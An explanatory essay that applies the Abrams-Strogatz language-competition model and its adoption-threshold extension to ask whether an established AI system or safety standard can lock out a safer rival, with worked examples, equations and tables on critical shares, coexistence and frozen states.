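# Can an incumbent AI system or safety standard lock out a safer rival? What the Abrams-Strogatz model with adoption thresholds predicts

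## The question, and what lock-in means

When a new AI system or safety standard appears, most users and developers already have one that works. Suppose a new system does the same jobs as the established one but more safely, for example by leaking less of its users' private data and making fewer dangerous mistakes. Suppose also that 5% of users have it. Its share may grow until the older system disappears, stay near 5%, or fall to zero. The outcome depends on more than safety, because what a person gains by switching can depend on how many others have switched.

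Economists have studied such contests for decades, using examples such as typewriters, railways and software. A second line of work comes from applied mathematics and physics. In 2003 Abrams and Strogatz published a short model of how people give up one language for another. *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (Seoane and Mira, 2017) describes the many models it prompted. In *Learning thresholds lead to stable language coexistence*, Tamm, Heinsalu and colleagues (2024) added a threshold, so that nobody takes up a language until enough other people speak it. If AI systems and safety standards followed the same rule, a safer system with 5% of users could fail however good it was. Tamm and colleagues wrote only about languages, and whether the rule applies to AI is an open question.

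The incumbent is the established system or standard, and y is its share of users. The safer rival is the system or standard that would do less harm, and it has the remaining share, x = 1 − y. In the example, the rival's starting share, x0, is 0.05.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Models of this kind use a rate equation, which gives the speed at which a share changes. The rival's share grows as people switch from the incumbent and shrinks as people switch back. If the rival has 50 of 1,000 users, and each month 2% of the incumbent's users switch to it and 10% of its own switch back, it gains 19 users in the first month, loses 5 and ends with 64. As the rival grows, it has more users to lose and fewer left to gain, so its growth slows. At about 167 users the gains and losses balance, with about 17 people moving each way every month.

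That balance is a stable state, meaning that the share returns to it after a small disturbance. If a burst of publicity lifted the rival to 200 users, it would lose 20 in the next month and win only 16. But a balance can also be unstable. The percentages are fixed here, but in models of language competition they rise with the share of the language that people move to, so gains lead to further gains. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, compares such a market to a pencil balanced on its point, which will fall in a direction nobody can predict.

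If the rival still has about 5% after a year, we can't tell why from market shares alone. The rival may be shrinking slowly; Tamm and colleagues mention languages whose shares shift by about a thousandth a year. The market may instead be in a frozen state, where nobody switches because neither option has enough users to draw anyone away from the other. With the incumbent at 95%, that would require the rival's users to be extremely reluctant to switch. Or the market may be in a coexistence state, where people keep switching in both directions at equal rates, such as twenty each way every month.

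A giveaway that gave the rival 30 extra users would distinguish a frozen state from a coexistence state. In a frozen state, the rival would keep those users as long as the change took neither option past its threshold, but in a coexistence state it would lose them again, because the giveaway wouldn't have changed the rates at which people switch between the options.

### What holds users in place

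Lock-in means that the incumbent keeps its position even though users would be better off if they all moved to the rival. Market share alone cannot establish this, because a better product might also have 95% of the market. Arthur uses the term more broadly, for market shares that small inducements cannot shift. His example is an island where drivers have settled on one side of the road. Paying a few drivers to switch would not move the rest, even if neither side is better.

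Under the narrower definition, lock-in is not the only reason a safer system can fail to replace the incumbent. Suppose the safer system protects bystanders, but its own users gain nothing from switching or lose a little speed. They would stay with the incumbent even if they could all switch together. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, and making it easier for users to switch would not fix it.

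A switching cost is the money, time, data or skill that a user or developer loses by changing to another option. A network effect exists when an option becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) traces both to a desire for compatibility. With switching costs, buyers want their own purchases to be compatible with one another, and with network effects, they want to be compatible with other users. A company that has written hundreds of instructions and tests for one AI model faces a switching cost, even if it is that model's only customer. A programmer who picks a model because colleagues have already built tools for it is responding to a network effect, even if the programmer has not yet invested anything in the model.

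Habit is a tendency to keep using something because one has used it before, whatever others use. It is easy to mistake for a switching cost, since both come from a person's own past. David notes in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that the Apple IIc computer of the 1980s had a switch that changed its keyboard from the standard QWERTY layout to something close to the rival Dvorak layout. Typists could therefore change layouts without buying a new machine, but they still had to retrain their fingers. Only a typist who knew both layouts equally well and still left the switch alone out of routine would be showing habit in the strict sense.

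The distinction matters for thresholds because a network effect depends on how many others have moved, which leads naturally to a rule like "nobody moves until enough others have". A switching cost or a habit deters a user just as much when the rival has a 50% share as when it has 5%, unless that deterrent weakens as the rival spreads. Network effects push toward a single winner, but switching costs can work against a large incumbent. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) describes a "fat-cat" effect: a firm that must charge old and new customers the same price has more to gain from its many captive customers than from winning new ones, so it prices high, entrants undercut it, and large shares tend to shrink.

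AI may also change these costs. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that language-model agents can translate between data formats and operate websites made for people, making it easy to leave a closed platform or use two at once. The paper infers this from what agents can do and does not measure how many people leave. It also warns of new lock-in around particular agent frameworks.

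### The economists' dispute

The case for lock-in begins with increasing returns, which means that a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that chance events can then commit an economy to a path that need not be efficient. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces a payoff table from the article. Technique A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten people who have chosen it. Technique B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. People arrive one at a time, see that A is worth more to them, and choose it. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if those 90 people had chosen it instead.

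With the same numbers, 20 people must accept a lower payoff from B before it matches an A that nobody has adopted. If A has a head start of 90 adopters, that number rises to 50. The comparison with languages is limited, though, because each adopter in Arthur's model chooses once and keeps the choice, so A wins by attracting newcomers. In the language models, existing speakers switch, and may switch back.

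The theory's famous example comes from David's history of the typewriter. At the start of the 1880s there were hardly more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival makers soon offered a keyboard whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Touch typing followed, and its teachers had adapted it to QWERTY from the beginning. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave more typists a reason to learn QWERTY. Retraining typists grew more expensive while altering machines grew cheaper, so between 1895 and 1905 the main producers of machines built on other principles began to offer QWERTY too. David explicitly rejects custom as the explanation. Buyers were free to choose, and each made a sensible choice given what the others had.

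People may fail to make a change that would benefit them all because each has a reason to wait for others to go first. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, explain that when a transition has to be gradual, the first to switch bear most of the temporary disadvantage of being incompatible with everyone else. They call the result "excess inertia". They also found that a new standard can instead win too easily and leave users of the old one stranded, so an installed base does not guarantee that an incumbent will keep its position.

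Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the theory and the QWERTY example. By Puffert's account, they argued that inferior outcomes are prevented because people can foresee the better one and somebody can profit by organising the move to it. In Arthur's table, the owner of B could sell below cost to the early adopters and recover the money later. Where nobody finds that worth doing, they said, the cost of the remedy probably exceeds the benefit, and the "inferior" outcome is the best available. They held that no one had demonstrated a case of lock-in that people could have remedied but did not. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining on the Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind such claims were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most.

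That badly weakens the keyboard example but does less damage to the theory. Puffert replies that foresight fails in the interesting cases, and that Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with the role of typing teachers. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, called their classification of such cases misleading for policy. Klemperer's point seems better. He argues that, whether or not Dvorak is superior, it is unclear what could have persuaded the first typists to wait for something better, so the market never really tested whether it is. He adds that Liebowitz and Margolis's wider doubt about whether network effects matter much is probably a minority view.

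Their objection applies more to AI systems than to safety standards. A company that owns a safer system can do what the owner of B does and sell at a loss until it has enough users. A safety standard often has no owner who could collect the later profit, so it is closer to Arthur's case. Foresight is a problem for both. People can measure typing speed with a stopwatch, but the harm that a safer system or standard prevents may be rare or in the future, and users may not learn which option was safer until most of them have chosen.

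### What a share counts

In the Abrams-Strogatz model, a language's share is its fraction of speakers. An AI system's share can be measured by users, spending, or tokens (the small pieces of text by which providers meter use), and the results can differ widely. Suppose the rival has 50 of 1,000 users, all programmers who each use twenty times as many tokens as one of the incumbent's users. The rival then has 5% of users and 51% of tokens. If its tokens cost half as much as the incumbent's, it has 34% of spending.

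The right measure of adoption depends on how other people's choices affect the user. The number of users matters when colleagues share files and advice. Revenue matters if it pays for improvements that bring in more customers, and token volume matters if a provider learns from use. A threshold of, say, 20% is meaningless unless it specifies which of these quantities it refers to.

Adoption of a safety standard is most naturally counted by the developers that adopt it or by the models it covers. If nine small developers adopt a standard and one very large developer does not, the standard has 90% of developers but may cover only a small fraction of the models people use. The number of peers may matter most to a developer deciding whether to join, while coverage of the models in use matters more to the public.

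All these counts assume that everyone uses only one of the two options. If some people use both, x and y no longer add up to 1. *Threshold model of language competition including the bilingual state* (Tamm, Heinsalu and colleagues, 2025) adds a third group for the equivalent case in language, bilingual speakers.

### From speakers to users

To apply these models of language competition to AI, we replace speakers with users or developers, and languages with systems or standards. The rival's relative pull takes the place of a language's prestige or status. It is the highest rate of switching to the rival divided by the sum of the highest rates in both directions. Tamm and colleagues note that researchers have used models of this family for religious affiliation and political polarization. They do not mention AI, and their evidence comes from censuses of speakers, so anything the equations imply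 about AI is an extrapolation.

Some of the differences are only matters of scale. The natural unit of time in the 2024 model is about 50 years, because migrant families typically lose their language in three generations. A user can change AI systems in an afternoon. The equations also assume a fixed population, but AI is still gaining new users, whom a rival may win more easily because they have nothing to switch from.

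A more serious difference is the reason for the threshold. Tamm and colleagues derive it from the idea that people pick up a language only if they meet its speakers often enough, or make the effort to study it only under enough social pressure. Someone can try a new AI system without meeting any of its other users, and the system answers just as well if it has none. A developer considering a safety standard is more like the language learner, because a standard is of little use until auditors know how to check it and customers or regulators recognise it, and they may not do so until enough developers have adopted it.

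## The original model: a better rival needs only a small start

The original model has no threshold, so an option attracts some people however few users it has. Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, assumed that the chance of switching to a language rises with its share of speakers and with its status, meaning the social and economic opportunities it offers them. They also assumed that everyone speaks only one language and that anyone can meet anyone else. With relative pull, γ, in place of status, as Tamm and colleagues write it, the rival's share changes at the rate

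dx/dt = γ(1 − x)x^a − (1 − γ)x(1 − x)^a

The first term is the flow of people to the rival from the share 1 − x who still use the incumbent, each switching at the rate γx^a. The second term is the flow back from the share x who use the rival, each leaving at the rate (1 − γ)(1 − x)^a. The exponent a, which physicists call volatility, sets how strongly the switching rate depends on the share of the option people switch to. With a = 1, halving the rival's share halves the rate at which each incumbent user switches to it. With a = 1.31, it cuts that rate by 60%.

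Suppose, using invented rates for two AI systems, that an incumbent user surrounded entirely by users of the rival would switch at a rate of 6% a month, and that a rival user surrounded entirely by incumbent users would switch back at 4% a month. The rival's relative pull is then 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6. If it has 50 of 1,000 users and a = 1.31, its small share reduces the 6% to about 0.12%, so it gains 1.1 users a month from the incumbent's 950. The 4% hardly falls, because the incumbent has 95% of users, so the rival loses 1.9 of its 50 users a month. It shrinks even though it has one and a half times the incumbent's pull. With 250 users, it would gain 7.3 a month, lose 6.9 and grow.

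### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent of 1.31 comes from data on endangered languages. Abrams and Strogatz fitted the equation to the numbers of speakers in 42 regions of Peru, Bolivia, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine, adjusting the starting share, the speed, the status and the exponent to match the data. They were surprised to find that the exponent was roughly constant across cultures, with a mean of 1.31 and a standard deviation of 0.25. In their published examples of Scottish Gaelic, Quechua and Welsh, the declining language had a status between 0.26 and 0.46, so the language replacing it had a relative pull of 0.54 to 0.74.

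The data are weaker than the number of regions suggests. When Abrams and Strogatz lacked a series of censuses, they used the ages of speakers in a single recent census, and they reconstructed the history of Quechua from the fraction of Catholic masses offered in it. They also chose endangered languages, so their curves show declines. We can learn little from them about how large a language would have to be to start growing, which is what matters for a new rival.

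### The critical share

When a is above 1, one side wins because a side that is small enough loses users faster than it can replace them. For the rival, the rate of gain per existing user is the first flow divided by x, or γ(1 − x)x^(a − 1), which falls towards zero as the rival shrinks. Each existing user's rate of leaving, meanwhile, stays close to 1 − γ. The resulting losses make recruiting harder still. The same is true of a small enough incumbent.

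Somewhere between the two extremes the flows balance, but the balance is unstable, like Arthur's pencil. To find it, set the two flows equal and divide both by x(1 − x). That leaves γx^(a − 1) = (1 − γ)(1 − x)^(a − 1), and solving for x gives

critical share = 1/[1 + (γ/(1 − γ))^(1/(a − 1))]

In *Language extinction and linguistic fronts*, Isern and Fort (2014) give the same formula for languages. The rival dies out if it starts below the critical share and takes over if it starts above it. The table shows the critical share for the average exponent, for an exponent one standard deviation higher, and for a = 2, where it equals 1 − γ.

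| Relative pull of the rival (γ) | Critical share, a = 1.31 | Critical share, a = 1.56 | Critical share, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 33% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 6% | 18% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 8% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.08% | 1.9% | 10% |

With the average exponent, a = 1.31, an incumbent can still lock out a better rival, but a rival with a clear advantage needs only a small initial share to win. A rival with 5% of users wins if its relative pull is above about 0.71, or two and a half times the incumbent's. The share a rival needs falls quickly as its advantage grows because the formula raises the ratio of the two pulls to the power 1/(a − 1), which is 3.2 here. Stauffer and Schulze, in *Microscopic and Macroscopic Simulation of Competition between Languages*, describe the same pattern in numerical solutions. A language that starts in the minority dies out at a status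 of 0.5 or 0.6 and wins at 0.7 and above, as the formula predicts for any start between 6% and 21%.

The results for a relative pull of 0.8 and 0.9, at the bottom of the table, need some caution because the winning languages in the published examples had a relative pull of at most 0.74. A critical share of 0.08% is also less than one person in a market of 1,000, and at that scale what a few people happen to do would matter more than the average flows.

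The share a rival needs depends on the exponent as well as the pull. Isern and Fort found that the best fits for individual languages gave values far from the average. For Quechua in Huánuco, Peru, the exponent was 1.98 and the relative pull of Spanish was 0.74. With those values, Spanish would have needed more than about 26% of the population to spread at all, whereas with an exponent of 1.31 the same pull would have needed only 3%. Isern and Fort call the 26% historically unreasonable, since it implies that Spanish speakers in a mostly Quechua region would have switched to Quechua. They propose a model in which people switch only towards the higher-status language, because its speakers almost never take up the other one. This model has no critical share, so the higher-status language can spread from any start. The incumbent's protection in the original equation therefore depends on the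 rival's users switching back.

"Better" in this model also means more attractive to people who might switch, and safety is only one part of that. *Modeling two-language competition dynamics* (Patriarca, Castelló and colleagues, 2012) describes this attractiveness, called prestige, as a single number that combines many factors. If a safer AI system is slower or refuses more requests, its relative pull might be 0.4, and with a = 1.31 it would then need 79% of users before it could take over. A rival that is much safer but no more attractive has a relative pull of 0.5 and needs half of users.

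### When the exponent is 1 or less

When a = 1, which of the two flows is larger no longer depends on the shares, and the equation reduces to dx/dt = (2γ − 1)x(1 − x). This is logistic growth, the S-shaped curve familiar from epidemics. The option with more pull wins from any starting share, so lock-in is impossible, but winning can take a long time. At the invented rates of 6% and 4% a month, a rival that began with 1% of users would need about 19 years to reach half.

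There is some evidence for this case too. *A mathematical model of social group competition* (Abrams, Yaple and Wiener, 2010) fitted the same equation to the growth of religious non-affiliation, using 85 sets of census data from nine countries. The fit was best around a = 1, but nearby values fitted almost as well, so the data do not fix the exponent precisely. This makes a large difference to an incumbent, because at a relative pull of 0.6 the critical share is zero if a = 1 and 21% if a = 1.31. The paper suggests that the model might also apply to Mac and PC users, but it fitted the model only to religion, and none of these exponents comes from data on AI.

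If a is below 1, a small option attracts people more strongly than its share would suggest. With a = 0.8, an option with 5% of users attracts people as strongly as one with 9% would if a were 1. Each side then recruits well when it is small, so neither can disappear, and the coexistence state, where the flows between them balance, is stable. At a relative pull of 0.6 and a = 0.8, the rival ends up with about 88% of users from any start above zero. Isern and Fort found an exponent of 0.92 for Wales as a whole. This implies that Welsh would survive indefinitely with about 3% of the population, which they also consider unreasonable unless its speakers live apart or policy protects them.

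The exponent a is called "volatility", which is confusing because a lower value means more volatile users. Physicists speak of high volatility when a is below 1, because people then change options readily, and of inertia when a is above 1. This inertia differs from habit, which would make a user slower to switch even after all their contacts had moved to the rival. In the model, that user switches at the highest rate whatever the exponent.

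### When people see only their neighbours

Abrams and Strogatz concluded that two languages cannot coexist stably. They explained existing bilingual societies by saying that the two groups had mostly lived apart and had only recently begun to mix. Who meets whom therefore matters, but in the equation everyone responds to shares of the whole population. A programmer choosing an AI system may know only what a few colleagues use.

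Vazquez, Castelló and San Miguel (2010), in *Agent Based Models of Language Competition*, placed individuals in a random network in which each person has the same number of neighbours and responds only to the share of them using each option. The two options coexist over a narrower range of conditions in this network than in a fully mixed population. With three neighbours each and a relative pull of 0.6, coexistence requires an exponent below about 0.3, whereas any value below 1 is enough in a fully mixed population. Vazquez and colleagues explain that in a mixed population every user of the more popular option is in contact with the minority and may switch to it. In a sparse network, some of these users have no such contact, and their clusters can grow until they fill the network.

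The range of exponents in which either side can win, depending on its starting share, also shrinks. In the same network, it begins only above about 1.8. Between 0.3 and 1.8, the only stable outcome is that everyone uses the option with more pull. To test this, Vazquez and colleagues ran many simulations that each began with a single user of one option among 100,000 users of the other. Even with an exponent of 1.8, some runs that began with one user of the favoured option ended with everybody using it. The exponent fitted to languages, 1.31, is well inside the range from 0.3 to 1.8, so a single adopter can start a takeover that would need 21% of the population if everyone met everyone.

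The same invented rates show why. In a mixed population of 100,000, one adopter is a negligible share of what anyone sees. If each person has only three neighbours, the adopter is a third of what each neighbour sees. With a = 1.31, each neighbour then switches at a rate of about 1.4% a month, or 4.3% for the three together, while the adopter goes back at 4%. The rival is therefore slightly more likely to gain a second user than to lose its first. About half of all lone adopters would still give up before anyone joined them, but a developer can try in many places at once. With ten neighbours each, the combined rate falls to 2.9%, and the rival is more likely to lose its first user than to gain a second. This fits the wider result, which Patriarca and colleagues also report, that the favoured option's advantage grows as people have fewer neighbours.

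A better AI system might therefore spread more easily through small teams that watch one another than through a market where everyone consults the same popularity ranking. People who consult the ranking respond to each system's overall share, as the original equation assumes.

But local contact can also help the less attractive option. Seoane and Mira describe simulations by Patriarca and Heinsalu in which speakers move around a map. A language with a status of 0.45 drove out one with 0.55 when its speakers began close together in a small area, but died out when they began more spread out. For the same reason, an incumbent concentrated in one industry could keep its users there and perhaps spread to other industries.

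Partial separation between groups may only delay the favoured option's win. Abrams and colleagues simulated 500 people in two groups, one for each option, with links between the groups a hundred times rarer than links within them. The favoured option still won, but later. However, they used a = 1, where it would win from any start anyway, so the simulation does not show that partial separation could keep a rival that starts below its critical share from losing.

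When two options are equally attractive, chance decides which one wins. Stauffer, Castelló and colleagues, in *Microscopic Abrams-Strogatz model of language competition*, simulated up to a billion individuals with a = 1. Their results matched the equation closely except when the two languages had equal status. In that case the equation keeps an even split for ever, but in the simulations random fluctuations eventually led everyone to speak the same language. If users find two AI systems equally attractive, chance could likewise leave only one in use, and the safer system would be no more likely to win than the other.

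All these predictions depend on the shape of the curve x^a. Abrams and colleagues show that if the curve relating switching to share bends in only one direction, there is at most one balance point between 0 and 100%. A threshold breaks that condition because its curve stays flat at low shares, climbs steeply and then levels off. Tamm and colleagues adopted such a curve partly because the original model does not reproduce the slowing decline of Welsh in Wales and Swedish in Finland.

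## The model with thresholds: four outcomes

In the original model, even a rival with a single user has some chance of winning another. Tamm and colleagues remove that chance when the rival's share of users is below a threshold, which they calculate from how often people meet.

### From meetings to a threshold

Each person meets N others a day, at random from the whole population. If a share x of the population speaks language X, a speaker of Y meets about Nx of them a day, and about NxT* over T* days. Tamm and colleagues assume that nobody can pick up a language without at least K* such meetings in the last T* days, because people forget what they do not repeat often enough. Switching therefore requires NxT* to be at least K*, so x must be at least

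x* = K*/(N T*)

The threshold for switching the other way, y*, has the same form but its own K*, because one language may be harder to learn than the other.

To apply the formula to AI, suppose a programmer talks about tools with two colleagues a day and will switch to a new coding model only after 12 conversations in 30 days with people who use it. The programmer has 60 conversations in that time, so 12/60, or 20%, of colleagues must use the new model before the programmer will switch. If the programmer talked with four colleagues a day, 10% would be enough.

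The formula works only if shares change slowly compared with T*, which is a more reasonable assumption for languages than for software. If a giveaway raised the new model's share from 5% to 25% overnight, the programmer would still remember mostly conversations from before it, and would need about 23 days to collect the 12 conversations. If the giveaway ended after two weeks and its users went straight back, it would not bring in anyone else.

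Values for K*, N and T* come from *A three-state language competition model including language learning and attrition* (Scialla, Liivand and colleagues, 2023), an earlier simulation study by three of the same researchers and a colleague. The simulated people had to use a new language 5,110 times within 730 days, an average of seven times a day, before they could speak it. Each person had between 8 and 24 meetings a day, a range based on studies of social contact. With these values, the formula gives a threshold of 88% for people with 8 meetings a day and 29% for people with 24. A threshold of 5% would require 140 meetings a day. Scialla and colleagues call their choice of 5,110 arbitrary, so the derivation gives a reason to expect a threshold but doesn't establish how high it is.

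Tamm and colleagues' other reason for a threshold is the social pressure that leads people to study a language. They give no formula for this, but support it by citing threshold models in research on opinions, learning and contagion.

### The equation

Above the threshold, Tamm and colleagues make the simplest possible assumption, which is that people switch at the highest rate whatever the share. The rival's share then changes at the rate

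dx/dt = γΘ(x − x*)(1 − x) − (1 − γ)Θ(1 − x − y*)x

This is the original equation with step functions, written Θ, in place of the powers x^a and (1 − x)^a. A step function equals 1 when the number in its brackets is positive and 0 when it is negative. The flow to the rival is therefore zero unless x is above x*, and the flow back is zero unless the incumbent's share, 1 − x, is above y*.

One unit of time in the model is one divided by the sum of the two highest switching rates. At the invented rates used earlier, 6% a month to the rival and 4% a month back, one unit is 1/0.10, or ten months. For languages, Tamm and colleagues first put the unit at several years, then settled on 50 years. The choice affects how long each outcome takes but not which one occurs.

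Each step function is either 0 or 1, so there are four cases, and in each the equation is simple enough to solve exactly.

| Shares | Who switches | dx/dt | Rival's share after time t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival below x*, incumbent above y* | Only the rival's users | −(1 − γ)x | x0·e^(−(1 − γ)t), falling to 0 |
| Rival above x*, incumbent below y* | Only the incumbent's users | γ(1 − x) | 1 − (1 − x0)·e^(−γt), rising to 100% |
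| Both below their thresholds | Nobody | 0 | x0, unchanged |
| Both above their thresholds | Users of both | γ − x | γ − (γ − x0)·e^(−t), moving towards γ |

When only the rival's users switch, its share falls further below the threshold, so the decline never reverses. A takeover is irreversible for the same reason. When users of both options switch, the two flows are γ(1 − x) and (1 − γ)x, and their difference simplifies to γ − x. The rival's share then moves towards γ, so a rival with a relative pull of 0.6 moves towards 60% of users. If the share crosses a threshold on the way, one of the flows stops. Coexistence therefore lasts only if γ lies between x* and 1 − y*.

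The two shares add up to 1, so both can be below their thresholds only if x* + y* is above 1, and both can be above them only if x* + y* is below 1. A market therefore can't have both a frozen state and a coexistence state unless its thresholds change.

Tamm and colleagues draw these conditions as a square diagram, with x* along the bottom and y* up the side. A diagonal marks where the thresholds add up to 1, and shares can freeze only above it. Below it, coexistence is possible inside a rectangle where x* is less than γ and y* is less than 1 − γ. In the two triangles between the rectangle and the diagonal, one option always ends up with everybody. Extinction and takeover are possible everywhere in the square, so an incumbent with a large enough share drives the rival out whatever the thresholds are.

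A market's position on this diagram depends on N, the number of meetings each person has a day. In the simulation by Scialla and colleagues, people need seven meetings a day with an option's users to adopt it, so both thresholds equal 7/N. When N is below 14, the thresholds add up to more than 1 and shares can freeze. Scialla and colleagues found that the frozen range disappears at 14. In the 2024 equation, with a relative pull of 0.6, one option takes the whole market when N is between 14 and about 17.5, and the two can coexist above that.

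### A rival at 5%, and a rival at 25%

If both thresholds are 0.2, a rival with 5% of users is below its threshold and the incumbent, with 95%, is far above its own. Only the rival's users switch, so the rival dies out whatever the relative pull. It loses half its users every 1.7 time units if γ = 0.6, and every 6.9 units if γ = 0.9. At the invented rates, a rival with 50 of 1,000 users loses two in the first month and gains none. After 17 months it has 25 users left, and after five years it has four or five.

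In the original model, with the average exponent of 1.31, a rival with this pull and this share also dies out. The two models give different results for rivals with more pull. At γ = 0.8, a rival in the original model needs a starting share of only 1.1%, so one with 5% would win. With a threshold of 20%, the rival with 5% dies out at γ = 0.8 and would still die out at γ = 0.99.

Below the threshold, none of the incumbent's users switch to the rival, so the rival declines at the rate its own users leave. Its half-life is four times as long at a relative pull of 0.9 as at 0.6, but in calendar time greater pull slows the decline only if it comes from keeping users. If the rival became twice as attractive to the incumbent's users, their highest rate of switching would rise from 6% to 12% a month and its relative pull from 0.6 to 0.75, but its half-life would still be 17 months. To reach a half-life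 of 69 months, or 6.9 units of ten months, it would have to reduce the share of its users who leave each month from 4% to 1%. A safer AI system in this position would last longer only if its own users had less reason to leave, and becoming more attractive to people who use something else would not help.

The equation also cannot explain how the rival reached 5% in the first place. If nobody switches to an option with less than 20% of users, every new option, as the incumbent once was, needs some other source of early users. In their 2025 paper on bilingual speakers, Tamm and colleagues describe learning below the threshold as "heavily suppressed", which is weaker than the zero in the equation and allows for a few early adopters.

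If the same rival starts with 25% of users, both options are above their thresholds. At γ = 0.6 and the invented rates, a rival with 250 of 1,000 users gains 45 in the first month and loses 10. In the original model, it gained 7.3 and lost 6.9. With thresholds, the rival passes half the market after about a year and settles at 60%, where 24 people switch in each direction every month.

If γ = 0.9, the rival's share grows toward 90%. When it reaches 80%, after 1.9 time units, the incumbent's share has dropped to the 20% threshold and the flow back to the incumbent stops. The rival then grows faster and takes over. With this threshold and starting point, the incumbent disappears only if the rival's relative pull is above 0.8, or more than four times the incumbent's.

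A rival that is past its threshold can do better in this model than in the original. In the original model with the average exponent, a rival with a relative pull of 0.4 needed 79% of users to win. In the model with thresholds, the same rival grows from 25% to 40% and stays there. It never wins the whole market, but a safer system that is somewhat slower or more expensive than the incumbent could keep 40% of users indefinitely.

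The outcome changes abruptly at the threshold. With γ = 0.6 and 190 of 1,000 users, the rival loses about eight users a month and gains none. With 210, it still loses about eight a month but gains 47. A difference of 20 users therefore determines whether the rival dies out or reaches 60% of the market, which is hard to believe of any real population.

The prediction of coexistence also depends on the assumption that the switching rate is constant above the threshold. Switching through meetings does not require a constant rate. Tamm and colleagues start with a rate proportional to the number of meetings, then replace it with a constant that applies above the threshold. If they had kept the proportional rate there, the flows would be γx(1 − x) and (1 − γ)x(1 − x), as in the original model with a = 1. The option with more pull would then win whenever both were above their thresholds, and there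 would be no coexistence state.

They do test a compromise, in which the rate above the threshold is partly constant and partly rises with the share. At a share just above zero, the rate would be a quarter of its maximum. Coexistence is still possible in that case, and with their relative pull of 0.55 the balance lies between 60% and 65%. Whether the incumbent and the rival can coexist therefore depends on how people respond to shares well above the threshold. The rival at 5% dies out in all these versions because nobody switches to it.

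### An incumbent with less pull

In their own examples, Tamm and colleagues model a language with a relative pull of 0.3, less than half that of its competitor. They start it at seven different shares of the population, from one eighth to seven eighths, and repeat this for three values of the thresholds.

| Both thresholds | Dies out from | Keeps part of the population from | Takes over from |
|---|---|---|---|
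| 0.2 | 1/8 | 2/8 to 6/8, settling at 30% | 7/8 |
| 0.35 | 1/8 to 5/8 | No start | 6/8 and 7/8 |
| 0.7 | 1/8 and 2/8 | 3/8 to 5/8, frozen at the starting share | 6/8 and 7/8 |

The right-hand column matters most for an incumbent. Here the less attractive language stands for an established AI system, and the more attractive one, with a relative pull of 0.7, stands for its rival. When the established system starts with seven eighths of users, it takes over completely at all three thresholds. In the original model with an exponent of 1.31, a rival with that pull needed only 6% of users to win, so it would have beaten the same incumbent from a starting share of one eighth.

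The middle row shows a decline in two stages. Both thresholds are 0.35, so a language that starts with half the speakers is above its threshold and still attracts some new ones, but its share falls toward 30%. Once the share drops below 35%, nobody else adopts the language. This happens after ln[(x0 − γ)/(x* − γ)] time units, which here is ln(0.20/0.05), or about 1.4.

A safer AI system with the same low pull could appear to be stabilizing shortly before its losses jump. Suppose 3% of the incumbent's users switch to the safer rival each month and 7% of the rival's users switch back. If the rival starts with 500 of 1,000 users, it loses a net 20 in the first month. As it shrinks, it has fewer users to lose and more people to recruit, so its losses slow to about five a month just above 350 users. Anyone watching its market share would expect it to level off near 300 users. But when it falls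 below the threshold of 350, it stops recruiting, and its net loss jumps to about 25 a month.

### When nobody switches

If people have ten meetings a day and need seven, the formula sets both thresholds at 0.7. A rival with 40% of users and an incumbent with 60% are then both below their thresholds, so nobody switches and the shares stay the same. Relative pull only sets the rates at which people switch once a threshold is passed, so the rival would stay at 40% whether it had nine times the incumbent's pull or a ninth of it.

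With the same thresholds, only a rival with between 30% and 70% of users is frozen. A safer rival with 5% dies out, just as it did when the thresholds were 0.2, because the incumbent's 95% share is well above the 70% at which the rival's users begin to leave.

For a rival to freeze at 5%, the incumbent's threshold, y*, would have to be above 95%. If the programmer with 60 conversations a month used the rival, more than 57 of those conversations would have to be with the incumbent's users before the programmer went back. Some people may be that committed, such as those who chose the safer system on principle. If most of a rival's users are not, a share that has stayed at 5% for years needs another explanation, such as a steady supply of new users from outside the model.

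The frozen state protects whichever side would otherwise lose, which may well be the rival. In the original model, with equal pull and an exponent of 1.31, any option that started below half died out, so a rival at 40% would have disappeared. High thresholds let it keep that 40%. Thresholds can therefore help a rival survive, but high ones also stop it from growing, which is a real loss if the rival is much safer.

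The two thresholds need not be equal. A small rival's own threshold, x*, determines when it starts to gain users, while the incumbent's, y*, determines whether it loses users in the meantime. In the extreme case, a developer that has rebuilt its work around a safer standard might never return to the old one, however many others used it. If every adopter were like this, y* would be 1 and the safer standard could never lose users. It could stay at 5% indefinitely. If a law or a large customer then pushed its share past x*, it would take over at any relative pull above zero, because nobody would switch back.

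## When people's thresholds differ, and what the language data show

With a sharp threshold of 20%, a rival with 190 of 1,000 users dies out, while one with 210 can win most of the market. The outcome changes so abruptly because the model gives everyone the same threshold. In practice, one programmer will try a new AI system as soon as a colleague recommends it, while another waits until half the office has switched. Tamm and colleagues note that language learners also differ in skill, education and age, and they rework the model with thresholds spread around an average.

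### From a step to an S-shaped curve

Suppose that personal thresholds follow a bell-shaped curve centred on x*, with a width w. When the rival has a share x, the people willing to join it are those whose thresholds are no higher than x. Their fraction, H(x), is close to 0 when x is far below the average threshold, passes a half near the average and approaches 1 above it. The step has become an S-shaped curve:

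H(x) = [S(x) − S(0)]/[S(1) − S(0)], where S(x) = 1/[1 + e^(−2(x − x*)/w)]

The subtraction and division only adjust the curve so that it starts at exactly 0 and ends at exactly 1. The rate equation keeps its form, with H in place of the steps:

dx/dt = γH(x)(1 − x) − (1 − γ)H(1 − x)x

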